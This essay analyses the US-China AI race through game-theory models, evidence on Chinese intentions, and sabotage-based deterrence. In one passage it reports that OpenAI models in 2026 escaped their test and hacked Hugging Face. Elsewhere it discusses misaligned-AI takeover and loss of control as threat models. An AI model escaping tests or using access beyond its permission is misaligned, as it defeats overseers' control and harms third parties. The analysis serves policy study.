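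Which game the countries are playing depends on facts about AI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the question to one comparison. Let A be the value of getting AGI first, B the value of getting it second, and c the expected harm to both countries if either cuts corners to go faster. Let x be the chance that a careful country still gets there first when its rival cuts corners. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

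(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in a trust dilemma if c is the larger side. The left side is what a country gains on average, before counting the harm, by racing against a careful rival. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the gain is 24. If cutting corners saved so little time that x was 0.4, the gain would be only 8, and a much smaller danger would make both countries prefer restraint.

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same point using probabilities, in reply to Hunter Ash's argument that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". Suppose racing has a probability q of ending in catastrophe, and catastrophe is D times as bad as winning is good. The expected loss from racing against a rival that holds back then exceeds the expected gain whenever q is above 1/(1 + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the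 threshold is 10 per cent. Ash's 50 per cent is right only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. A commenter replied that this might be so for a leader who expected superintelligence to save them from ageing and death.

These comparisons treat the race as a single decision. Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. If one country cuts corners, the other notices after a round and does the same from then on. Suppose careful and hasty work bring equal benefits until AGI arrives. A country then gains from cheating only if 24 multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the current round exceeds the harm. If the harm is 10, a single decision would be a prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated race, however, a 5 per cent chance of AGI in each round reduces the expected gain from cheating to 1.2, and restraint is stable. If the chance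 is 50 per cent, the expected gain is 12 and restraint breaks down. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI is far off than when it is near.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that governments could have reason to cooperate once a model includes dangers that accumulate as AI advances.

### How rivals' number, hostility and knowledge affect safety

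*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of disaster. The teams also share a level of enmity. At 0 they don't mind who succeeds, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

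When μ is 1, dropping every precaution helps as much as the largest possible advantage in skill. The formulas then give these chances of disaster.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, nobody knows any team's capability | 50 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Enmity 1, everyone knows every team's capability | 67 per cent | 83 per cent |
| Enmity 0.5, nobody knows any team's capability | 0 per cent | 60 per cent |
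| Enmity 0.5, everyone knows every team's capability | 42 per cent | 67 per cent |

More teams and more hostility make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does knowing how the teams' capabilities compare. At full enmity, a team that knows it is only 0.1 ahead has to cut its safety level to 0.1, or the runner-up could gain by taking slightly more risk and overtaking it. Teams without this knowledge have no particular close rival to fear, so they choose a moderate safety level.

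Adding teams occasionally makes the race safer. If skill matters much more than cutting corners, and each team knows only its own skill, then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats several others. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing how close a rival is makes a racer more reckless, whereas Kreps thinks rivals would be safer if they could follow each other's progress. Both can be right, because the teams in the model have no way to make an agreement, while two governments that want to stop racing each need to see what the other is doing.

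The high risks in the table partly reflect the choice of payoffs. At full enmity, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster that might kill everyone, so a team that is about to lose risks nothing by gambling. Few governments would say the two outcomes are equally bad.

### When both countries would rather pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that limit and allow catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. They conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each country's own interest. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, but the equations are simple enough for readers to check.

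Their model has two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, and four quantities:

- the capability gap, Δ, which is 0 when the countries are level
- the winner's advantage, W, between 0 and 1: a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W
- the cost of uncontrolled AI, C: a catastrophe is worth −C to both countries, whoever causes it
- technological uncertainty, σ, which determines how much the capability gap matters.

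Each country either pauses, which carries no risk, or races. If a racing country wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. When both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A country that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 if σ is 0.1. The countries end up in one of four situations, depending on the numbers.

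- In Safe Harmony, catastrophe is so costly that both countries pause.
- In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe.
- In Trust, each country pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Suppose W is 1, so that the loser gets nothing, and σ is 0.1. Near parity, with Δ at 0, each country wins half the time if both pause, for an average payoff of 0.5. A country that races alone wins 82 per cent of the time, and its average payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.6. But if the rival is already racing, pausing is worthwhile only when C exceeds about 8.9. So the world is Preemption when C is below about 1.6, Trust when it is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when it is higher.

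When the gap is large, with Δ at 0.3, the frontrunner wins 95 per cent of the time if both countries pause. If only the laggard races, its chance of winning rises from 5 to 18 per cent, so racing is worth the danger unless C is above 3.9. The frontrunner should pause whatever the laggard does. If the laggard races, pausing lowers the frontrunner's chance of winning from 95 to 82 per cent, but racing would turn 15 per cent of the frontrunner's wins into catastrophes. The world is therefore Subversion when C is below 3.9 and Safe Harmony when C is above it.

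These thresholds depend heavily on the chosen numbers. The table shows how they move when the countries are level and one thing changes.

| Countries at parity | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15 per cent risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
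| Racing is only 5 per cent risky but gains as much speed | 6.8 | 32 |
| Pausing still leaves a 10 per cent risk | 6.0 | 29 |

The last two rows change the model itself. Roussel and colleagues use the 15 per cent to set both the danger of racing and the speed that racing gains, although there is no reason to expect one number to fit both. They base it on surveys that asked researchers to estimate the chance of very bad outcomes from AI, but not how much of the danger comes from racing or how much a pause would remove.

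The most important assumption is that pausing removes all the danger. In the equations, one of the countries still gets superintelligence after a mutual pause, and always safely, so the pause is closer to careful development that never fails than to a moratorium. If careful development still led to catastrophe 10 per cent of the time, racing would add little danger, and C would have to be nearly four times as high before either country preferred mutual restraint. Roussel and colleagues also end the game when one country wins, but the country that came second might still build an uncontrolled superintelligence.

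A government acts on its own estimate of C, and Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates are rising. They cite the 2023 open letters on AI risk, the declaration 28 countries signed that year at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, and new government AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump has since revoked an American executive order they also cite. The recent calls for a slowdown are better evidence that concern is rising, but they came from AI companies and their staff.

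### How racing could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman turn the racers' own assumptions against them. If superintelligence brings a decisive advantage and governments know it, racing creates three dangers.

A state that leads the race to superintelligence risks an attack by its rival before its project succeeds. The leader could avoid this only if the rival didn't understand what superintelligence would do, didn't know how far the project had got, or expected to win. But the argument for racing assumes that the rival does understand, and a project that fills enormous data centres would be hard to hide. If the rival expected to win, it would have to be close behind, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

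Loss of control is also more likely when a lead would be decisive. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its owner's army too. A lead is decisive only if AI improves extremely fast, which is also when developers have the least time to adapt their methods of control.

The third danger, which Forethought also warns of, is that the few people in charge of the system seize power at home. That could end the democracy the United States had raced to protect, even if the country won the race.

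This argument works only against the strong form of premise 3. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a state can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

Even against the strong form, this argument proves less than it seems to. In the comparison by Abraham and colleagues, a decisive advantage raises both c and A − B, and the countries are in a trust dilemma only if c rises enough. Katzke and Futerman even describe a case in which a rational United States would race. It believes that its own superintelligence would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, that China has a 20 per cent chance of building one if America doesn't, and that a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as extinction. An agreement would stop America from racing only if it brought China's chance below 10 per cent.

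Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that the dangers are larger than racers admit. They list five ways AI could lead to catastrophe: a takeover by misaligned AI, the misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Solving alignment would directly prevent only the takeover. If each of the five had an independent 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent.

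Advocates of racing often reply that safety research needs advanced models, both as subjects and as tools, so slowing down would delay that research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that advanced models help. But if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Testing for dangerous behaviour is also much less useful if competitive pressure keeps a company from stopping when it finds some. And better models can't do much to speed up the laws and political agreements needed to address several of the five dangers.

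To reflect these risks, they lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 in their table. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because 1 is better than the 0 a country gets by holding back alone. Their case therefore depends on a further claim, that a country's choice affects its rival's. Suppose the rival sees what the country does and copies it with probability m. Holding back is better if m is above 80 per cent with the original payoffs, or above 67 per cent with the lower payoff for mutual racing. They warn against reading much into the exact payoffs, but the worse a mutual race would be, the less certain a country has to be that its rival will follow its example.

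Rendall and colleagues weigh the risks of being overtaken, war and loss of control in a race. A country might have a 70 per cent chance of finishing first, a 10 per cent chance of a war during the race, and a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. If these were independent, its chance of finishing first without a war or loss of control would be only about 54 per cent.

Of the three reasons not to race, the risk of being overtaken is the weakest, because a country that holds back alone is more likely to be overtaken. This risk counts against racing only if racing makes the rival try harder. Rendall and colleagues think this could happen, because they doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now.

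In one account, a race might lead to war even if neither side plans an attack. Neither side could measure the other's AI accurately, so each could overestimate its own strength. One side might enter a crisis unaware that the other had already hacked its systems, and both might expect to win. A government falling behind might also let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to help it retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders.

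On loss of control, they point out that the least cautious developer can determine the outcome for everyone. If five developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system was safe, the chance of at least one making that mistake would be 41 per cent. One country can't remove this danger by holding back alone, so it is a stronger argument for mutual restraint than for unilateral restraint.

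### Whether the racers' replies succeed

Aschenbrenner's main reply is that either side could secretly break an agreement and gain a decisive advantage before the other noticed. In a prisoner's dilemma, he would be right to expect cheating, since each side gains by it even when it trusts the other. In a trust dilemma, a country cheats only if it suspects that its rival is cheating, so verification has to make each side confident enough that the other is complying, but not certain.

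How confident a country must be that its rival will hold back depends on the danger. In the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, losing is as bad as winning is good, and a country should hold back if its confidence that the rival will do so exceeds (1 − q)/(qD), where q is the risk of catastrophe and D is how bad catastrophe is relative to how good winning is. If D is nine, a 12 per cent risk requires 81 per cent confidence, a 20 per cent risk requires 44 per cent, and a 30 per cent risk requires 26 per cent. Katzke and Futerman are therefore right that imperfect verification can be enough, but it has to be very good if governments think the risk is only just above the threshold of 10 per cent. Governments that fear defeat more also need more confidence. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, a 20 per cent risk would require 62 per cent confidence.

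A second reply is that China, or a future American government, may not believe in the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess it in the same way, and acknowledge that different perceptions would change the game. Using the thresholds from Roussel and colleagues, suppose the countries are level, but one puts C at 5 and the other at 1. The sceptical country races whatever the other does, because its C is below 1.6. The worried country would have paused alongside a partner, but it now races too, because its C is below 8.9, even though it considers the race a terrible mistake.

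The worried country may still be able to change the sceptic's mind by sharing evidence of dangerous behaviour. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions as well, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This could work without trust or a treaty, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. But making racing safer also gives countries less reason to stop, which is why the threshold in the table rose from 1.6 to 6.8 when the risk fell to 5 per cent. If both countries were going to race anyway, a 5 per cent risk would still be much better than a 15 per cent one.

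Racers also say that the follower gains whenever the leader pauses. The Subversion world shows that the follower can gain, but how much this should worry the leader depends on the size of the gap. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. At parity, a country that pauses alone reduces that chance only to 12 per cent, and its own chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to 18 per cent. With the large gap, a leader that pauses alone reduces the chance of catastrophe to under 3 per cent and still wins 82 per cent of the time.

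So the reply is strong when the countries are nearly level and much weaker when one is far ahead. Roussel and colleagues don't say how many months of lead correspond to a gap of 0.3, so we can't use their model to judge whether a lead of three to eight months is enough for the United States to pause alone. The reply also doesn't apply to a pause that both countries make together, because the follower then doesn't narrow the gap.

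## Whether China is racing towards superintelligence

A Chinese government might race to superintelligence whatever anyone else does, race only if it thought the United States was racing, or prefer to stay close behind and put AI to use. Advocates of racing often say that American restraint would be pointless because China will race regardless. Only the first kind of government makes a joint slowdown hopeless. The second kind is in a trust dilemma, and would hold back if it believed the United States was doing the same.

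A state racing to superintelligence would sacrifice other aims to get there first, which goes beyond wanting to be good at AI. The evidence on whether China is doing this comes from what its leaders say, what its companies build and what the state pays for, and these sources support somewhat different conclusions.

### What Chinese leaders say they want

Chinese leaders have wanted to lead in AI for years. In its 2017 plan, the State Council called AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in October 2018 that developing AI faster would help China win the initiative in global technology. Neither statement was about superintelligence.

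The government's most detailed plan is the "AI+" initiative of August 2025, which is mainly about adoption. The State Council is aiming for more than 70 per cent penetration of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. *智能技术与教育变革双重治理研究* (Huang, 2026), a study of AI in education, quotes the plan's instruction to build AI into every element of teaching. According to Transformer, the plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change.

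The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term can also be translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may just mean a flexible system that works in many industries. China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals in the next five years.

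These public plans set spending priorities for thousands of local officials, so they are better evidence than a speech, though they wouldn't reveal a secret programme. An official with an adoption target has a reason to put AI into factories and clinics, but little reason to pay for a giant training run.

### What the companies are building, and what the state pays for

Some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, as OpenAI is. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and was only a step towards the real goal, superintelligence. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they are pursuing AGI.

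Chinese companies have much less money to spend on advanced AI than American ones. Alibaba announced in 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan on computing and AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year, while American companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. Transformer notes that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

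Low spending might mean that Chinese companies are less interested in superintelligence, or only that they can't buy enough chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less capital. These companies might spend very differently if they had the chips.

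Chinese researchers also disagree about how to get to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think a true AGI would need a body so that it could interact with the physical world. Money for AGI research in China may therefore go to robotics.

The state's own spending is large but spread widely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites as evidence the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI. That money is promised over five years, or about $28 billion a year, to finance a whole supply chain. As of May 2026, Transformer had found no concerted government effort to pool the country's compute, which a state-led attempt at AGI would need.

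### Whether Americans invented the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues in a 2026 book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. The three-doctrines paper reproduces a longer statement of the same argument, which holds that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

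American companies did profit from the claim that China is racing towards superintelligence, but that doesn't make it false. Ó hÉigeartaigh's stronger evidence is about China itself, where plans don't include AGI and nobody has centralised the compute.

Several other writers agree with him, including the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, but there is less independent support than the number of publications suggests. The Transformer article is based on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also think no race to AGI is under way, are Rendall's two co-authors. Their article with Rendall does add an argument of its own. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their nuclear programmes secret and under strict control, but neither the United States nor China yet treats AI that way. The US government has even loosened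 its limits on selling chips to China several times, which would be surprising if it were racing to superintelligence.

### Evidence of Chinese ambition

The longer version of the argument is directed only at the stronger forms of the race story, as it must be, because ordinary rivalry is real. Chinese institutions understand that AI affects national power. In their draft report *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance and Alibaba wrote that AI could change the balance of power between countries, that competition was fierce and that the United States was ahead.

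China's armed forces plan around AI too. The government's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon, and Xi's report to the 2022 party congress called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020. The contracts covered uses such as autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and predicting when equipment would need repair. These uses can make an army more dangerous to Taiwan without superintelligence. This evidence supports the mild form of premise 3, though the contracts predate ChatGPT and can't show what the army wants now.

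China also wants to lead in setting rules. According to Asia Times (2026), it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. This year it also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization based in the city. A government can do all this without having the best models, and it might even be content with second place, since the leader pays for the failed experiments.

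### What changed in 2026

Chinese officials and party writers began to discuss loss of control much more openly in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their test and hacked Hugging Face. A commentary published afterwards on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, compared the models to students who climb out of the exam hall to search the teacher's desk for the answers. Zhong (2026) wrote in the commentary, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. But Zhong insisted that the answer was to speed up governance, not to refuse to develop AI, and criticised Europe for regulating too strictly.

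Xi and Trump agreed in May to hold talks between their governments on AI, China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). These would be the first such talks since Trump returned to office. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) listed the risks of frontier models among the subjects.

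When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, the two leaders formally launched an AI dialogue but left their competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The main result was an agreement to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to discuss a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. But the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments". Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump said he would leave American regulation unchanged. The meeting therefore gave Chinese officials more evidence that the United States was racing than it gave American officials that China was.

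The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name covered the whole technology, including chatbots, so agreeing to it isn't evidence either way about whether Xi wants to build machines far smarter than people.

On 3 November, China's planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. The State Council had listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 without producing one, so the announcement is only a modest sign of urgency.

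The stronger statement came on 16 November in Qiushi itself. Qing's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the practical difficulties of governing AI worldwide, states in one sentence that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI might develop goals people didn't intend during an intelligence explosion, and that the result could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. Eleven days later, the journal's website republished that part of the essay as Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which indicates that the sentence was deliberate. Only two months earlier, China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's warnings.

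The rest of the essay offers less hope for a joint slowdown. Qing wants red lines and AI that always stays under human control, but proposes no limit on training more powerful models. Because trust between the big powers is so low, the essay recommends that countries begin with less sensitive work such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. It blames the low trust on "individual countries" that keep imposing export controls.

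The warning can also be read as a reason for concern, because it suggests that some Party theorists take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously. A government that had never heard of the idea would have no reason to race towards one, but these theorists could conclude either that nobody should start one or that China must not let the United States start one first. The essay takes the cautious side, but it makes Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument somewhat less reassuring, because that argument relies partly on Beijing not thinking about AI in these terms.

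### How belief in a race can start one

Suppose the US government believes that China is racing, so it restricts China's access to chips and announces that America will dominate. Chinese officials conclude that the US is trying to use a technology it considers decisive to hold China down. They invest heavily in domestic chips and begin to take the idea of decisive AI seriously. American analysts then cite the new spending as proof that China was racing all along.

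Scholars described this danger well before ChatGPT. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh on the risks of talking about a race, whether or not one exists. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) treats the belief that China must be beaten as a possible risk in itself.

There are now some signs that America's talk of a race is affecting the debate in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI action plan. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Asia Times reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more controls will only push Chinese firms to become self-sufficient. *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (Yu, 2026),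 an opinion column on the Sina news site, retells Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* for Chinese readers, including its forecast of AGI before 2030 and its picture of competition between states. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (Su and Jia, 2025) argues against two comparisons on which much of this thinking depends, between AI and nuclear weapons and between the US-China rivalry and the Cold War.

This evidence shows that American policy has hardened Chinese attitudes and strengthened the case for domestic chips, but people sometimes claim it shows more. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and making chips at home is different from racing to superintelligence.

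The Cold War offers a clearer case. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States built about a thousand Minuteman missiles anyway, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union had more than a thousand missiles too. The Soviets might have built many of them in any case, and this kind of uncertainty usually makes it hard to prove that a belief caused a race.

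A mistaken belief that China is racing can come to look right if the United States acts on it. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance that China is already racing, and that if it isn't, there is a 50 per cent chance that an American race would lead it to start. If the United States races, the chance of a Chinese race is then 20 per cent plus half of the other 80, or 60 per cent. An official who had been certain from the start that China was racing would probably feel vindicated by a Chinese race, even if the American one had prompted it.

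### Telling a racer from a follower

The 20 per cent still matters because if the United States slowed down while China was secretly racing, it would lose part of its lead before it noticed. If noticing took four months, a complete stop would cut an eight-month lead to four months and turn a three-month lead into a one-month deficit. Working at half speed would lose only two months, so even the three-month lead would shrink to one month rather than disappear. The United States would therefore lose much less by trusting China if the signs of a race showed up early.

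| What to watch | A racing China would | A China that follows and deploys would | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Pool chips in one or a few projects | Leave them spread among companies and provinces | No concerted pooling by May 2026, according to Transformer |
| Foreign chips | Take every good chip it could get | Turn some down to help its own chipmakers | In 2025 regulators told big companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips |
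| Secrecy | Stop companies publishing their best models | Let them publish to win users | Many leading models are open, but in 2025 Beijing advised AI leaders against travel to the US |
| Official targets | Reward more capable models | Reward wider use | "AI+" sets targets for use |
| Dangerous behaviour in a Chinese model | Keep training | Stop, or at least report it | No public test yet |

The first row is the most informative because pooling compute would be expensive, would anger the companies that lost their chips, and would be hard to hide from their staff. Speeches are the least informative, since a government would promise safe AI that benefits everyone whether or not it was racing. The travel advice could equally be a precaution against arrests or spying. The refusal of Nvidia's chip might reflect fear of hidden surveillance features, though it would still be a strange choice for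 a government that expected the contest to be over in two years.

On this evidence, China in late 2026 appears to be following the United States and deploying AI rather than racing towards superintelligence, although several Chinese companies would go further if they had the chips. This is a reason to doubt that China will push ahead regardless of what the United States does, but it is weaker evidence about what China will do next year. Building a new cluster of data centres takes a year or more and is visible to satellites, but the Chinese government has enough control over its companies to order them to share existing chips much sooner. Because Chinese models are only months behind, China could also decide to race quite late and still be a serious competitor.

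## Sabotage, deterrence and preventive war

China could respond to an American lead by racing to catch up or by trying to stop American projects before they succeed. The United States would have the same options if China pulled ahead. For the worst cases, Stokes advises Washington to consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, even before the system is finished. Data centres are already targets in war; Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States.

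### Why rational states fight

War is costly, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail. He imagined two sides dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives each side more than $30.

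Private information can prevent a deal. If two sides are dividing $100 and each is sure it would win a war, each values war at $80 after the cost of fighting, and no division satisfies both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and revealing a real advantage can destroy it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better intelligence, but couldn't prove its strength without revealing how it planned to win.

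AI creates the same difficulty. Satellites can measure a data centre, but as Delaney notes, it is much harder to tell from outside which algorithms it runs. A government that demonstrated a secret hacking model to win concessions would also show its rival what to defend against.

Bargaining can also fail because a country can't commit itself to keeping its side of the deal. A rising power might promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is strong it will have reason to demand more, and nobody can enforce the promise. The declining power may therefore prefer to fight now. In Fearon's account, this can happen even if neither country misjudges the other or wants conquest, and even if the declining power doesn't expect to be attacked. It may fight because it fears having to accept worse terms in peacetime later.

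His model shows why the size of the shift matters. Suppose a leader and a rival divide something worth 1 unit a year, and each values next year's share at 90 per cent of this year's, so that having everything for ever is worth 10. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning everything, so war is worth 5 to the rival, minus its losses from fighting. If the leader's chance of winning rises to 55 per cent next year and stays there, the leader can keep the peace by giving the rival this year's whole unit, which makes up for slightly worse terms later. But if the leader will have a decisive advantage next year, the rival can expect nothing from then on, and the most the leader can offer is this year's 1 unit. The rival then does better by fighting unless its losses would exceed 4 units, or 40 per cent of everything at stake.

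A nuclear war would probably harm China more than that, which is a reason to doubt that China would start one over AI. Sabotage with little downside might still be worth trying. Historically, shifts in power also seem to have seldom caused wars on their own. Germany risked war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing strength, but Fearon thinks this fear mattered in combination with other causes.

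A decisive advantage may also seem indivisible, since two countries can't both have one. Fearon doubts that many disputes are really indivisible, and Powell (2006) argues that such cases are actually commitment problems. The United States and China could in theory draw lots for who builds superintelligence first, but the loser would still have no reason to trust the winner.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

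*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan for managing this danger. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had both pressed Washington to stay ahead of China. All three still oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they think China would attack it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a country whether or not the rival can control it, because a rival in control can dominate everyone else and a loss of control puts everyone in danger. A government that expects either outcome would rather disable the project than wait. AI projects are also fairly easy to disable, since they depend on huge data centres and on companies with weak security. Any great power that tries to dominate through AI can therefore expect its rivals to sabotage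 the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already exists.

A government could choose from a ladder of responses, starting with the mildest:

1. spying on the project
2. covert sabotage that spoils the training of a model
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
4. physical strikes on the same targets
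5. wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, but that rivals would have to work to keep the standoff stable. They propose that rivals explain what would provoke each response, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that can distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service. They also propose that rivals agree not to make their data centres invulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 for a similar reason. A country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

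Hendrycks and colleagues treat deterrence as one part of a larger strategy. They recommend nonproliferation to deal with terrorists and rogue states, which may not respond to threats. This means tracking advanced chips and protecting the weights of dangerous models. They also want countries to stay competitive by making chips and drones at home, attracting foreign scientists, and using AI in their economies and armed forces. A country that followed this advice could still try to lead, but not by so much that its rivals felt they had to attack.

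### How sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Warning systems can detect a missile launch | Satellites can see data centres, but not what the models inside can do |
| Speed | A missile takes about half an hour to reach another continent | Superintelligence might follow automated research within years, months or even days |
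| Red line | A nuclear attack | A judgment that a project has become too dangerous |
| Chance of success | Some surviving weapons would almost certainly get through | Sabotage might cause a long delay, a short one or none |
| What the attacker risks | Its own destruction | Anything from a diplomatic protest to nuclear war |

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas under MAIM a country acts before its rival has attacked anyone. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the nuclear comparison was only a way of explaining the idea, and that American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a closer parallel.

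Past strikes on nuclear programmes are a limited guide to attacks on AI projects. The best-known strikes hit Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, and none of these countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, but did not go ahead. An open attack on AI projects in China or the United States would be much riskier, because both countries have nuclear weapons.

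### Whether the threat would deter anyone

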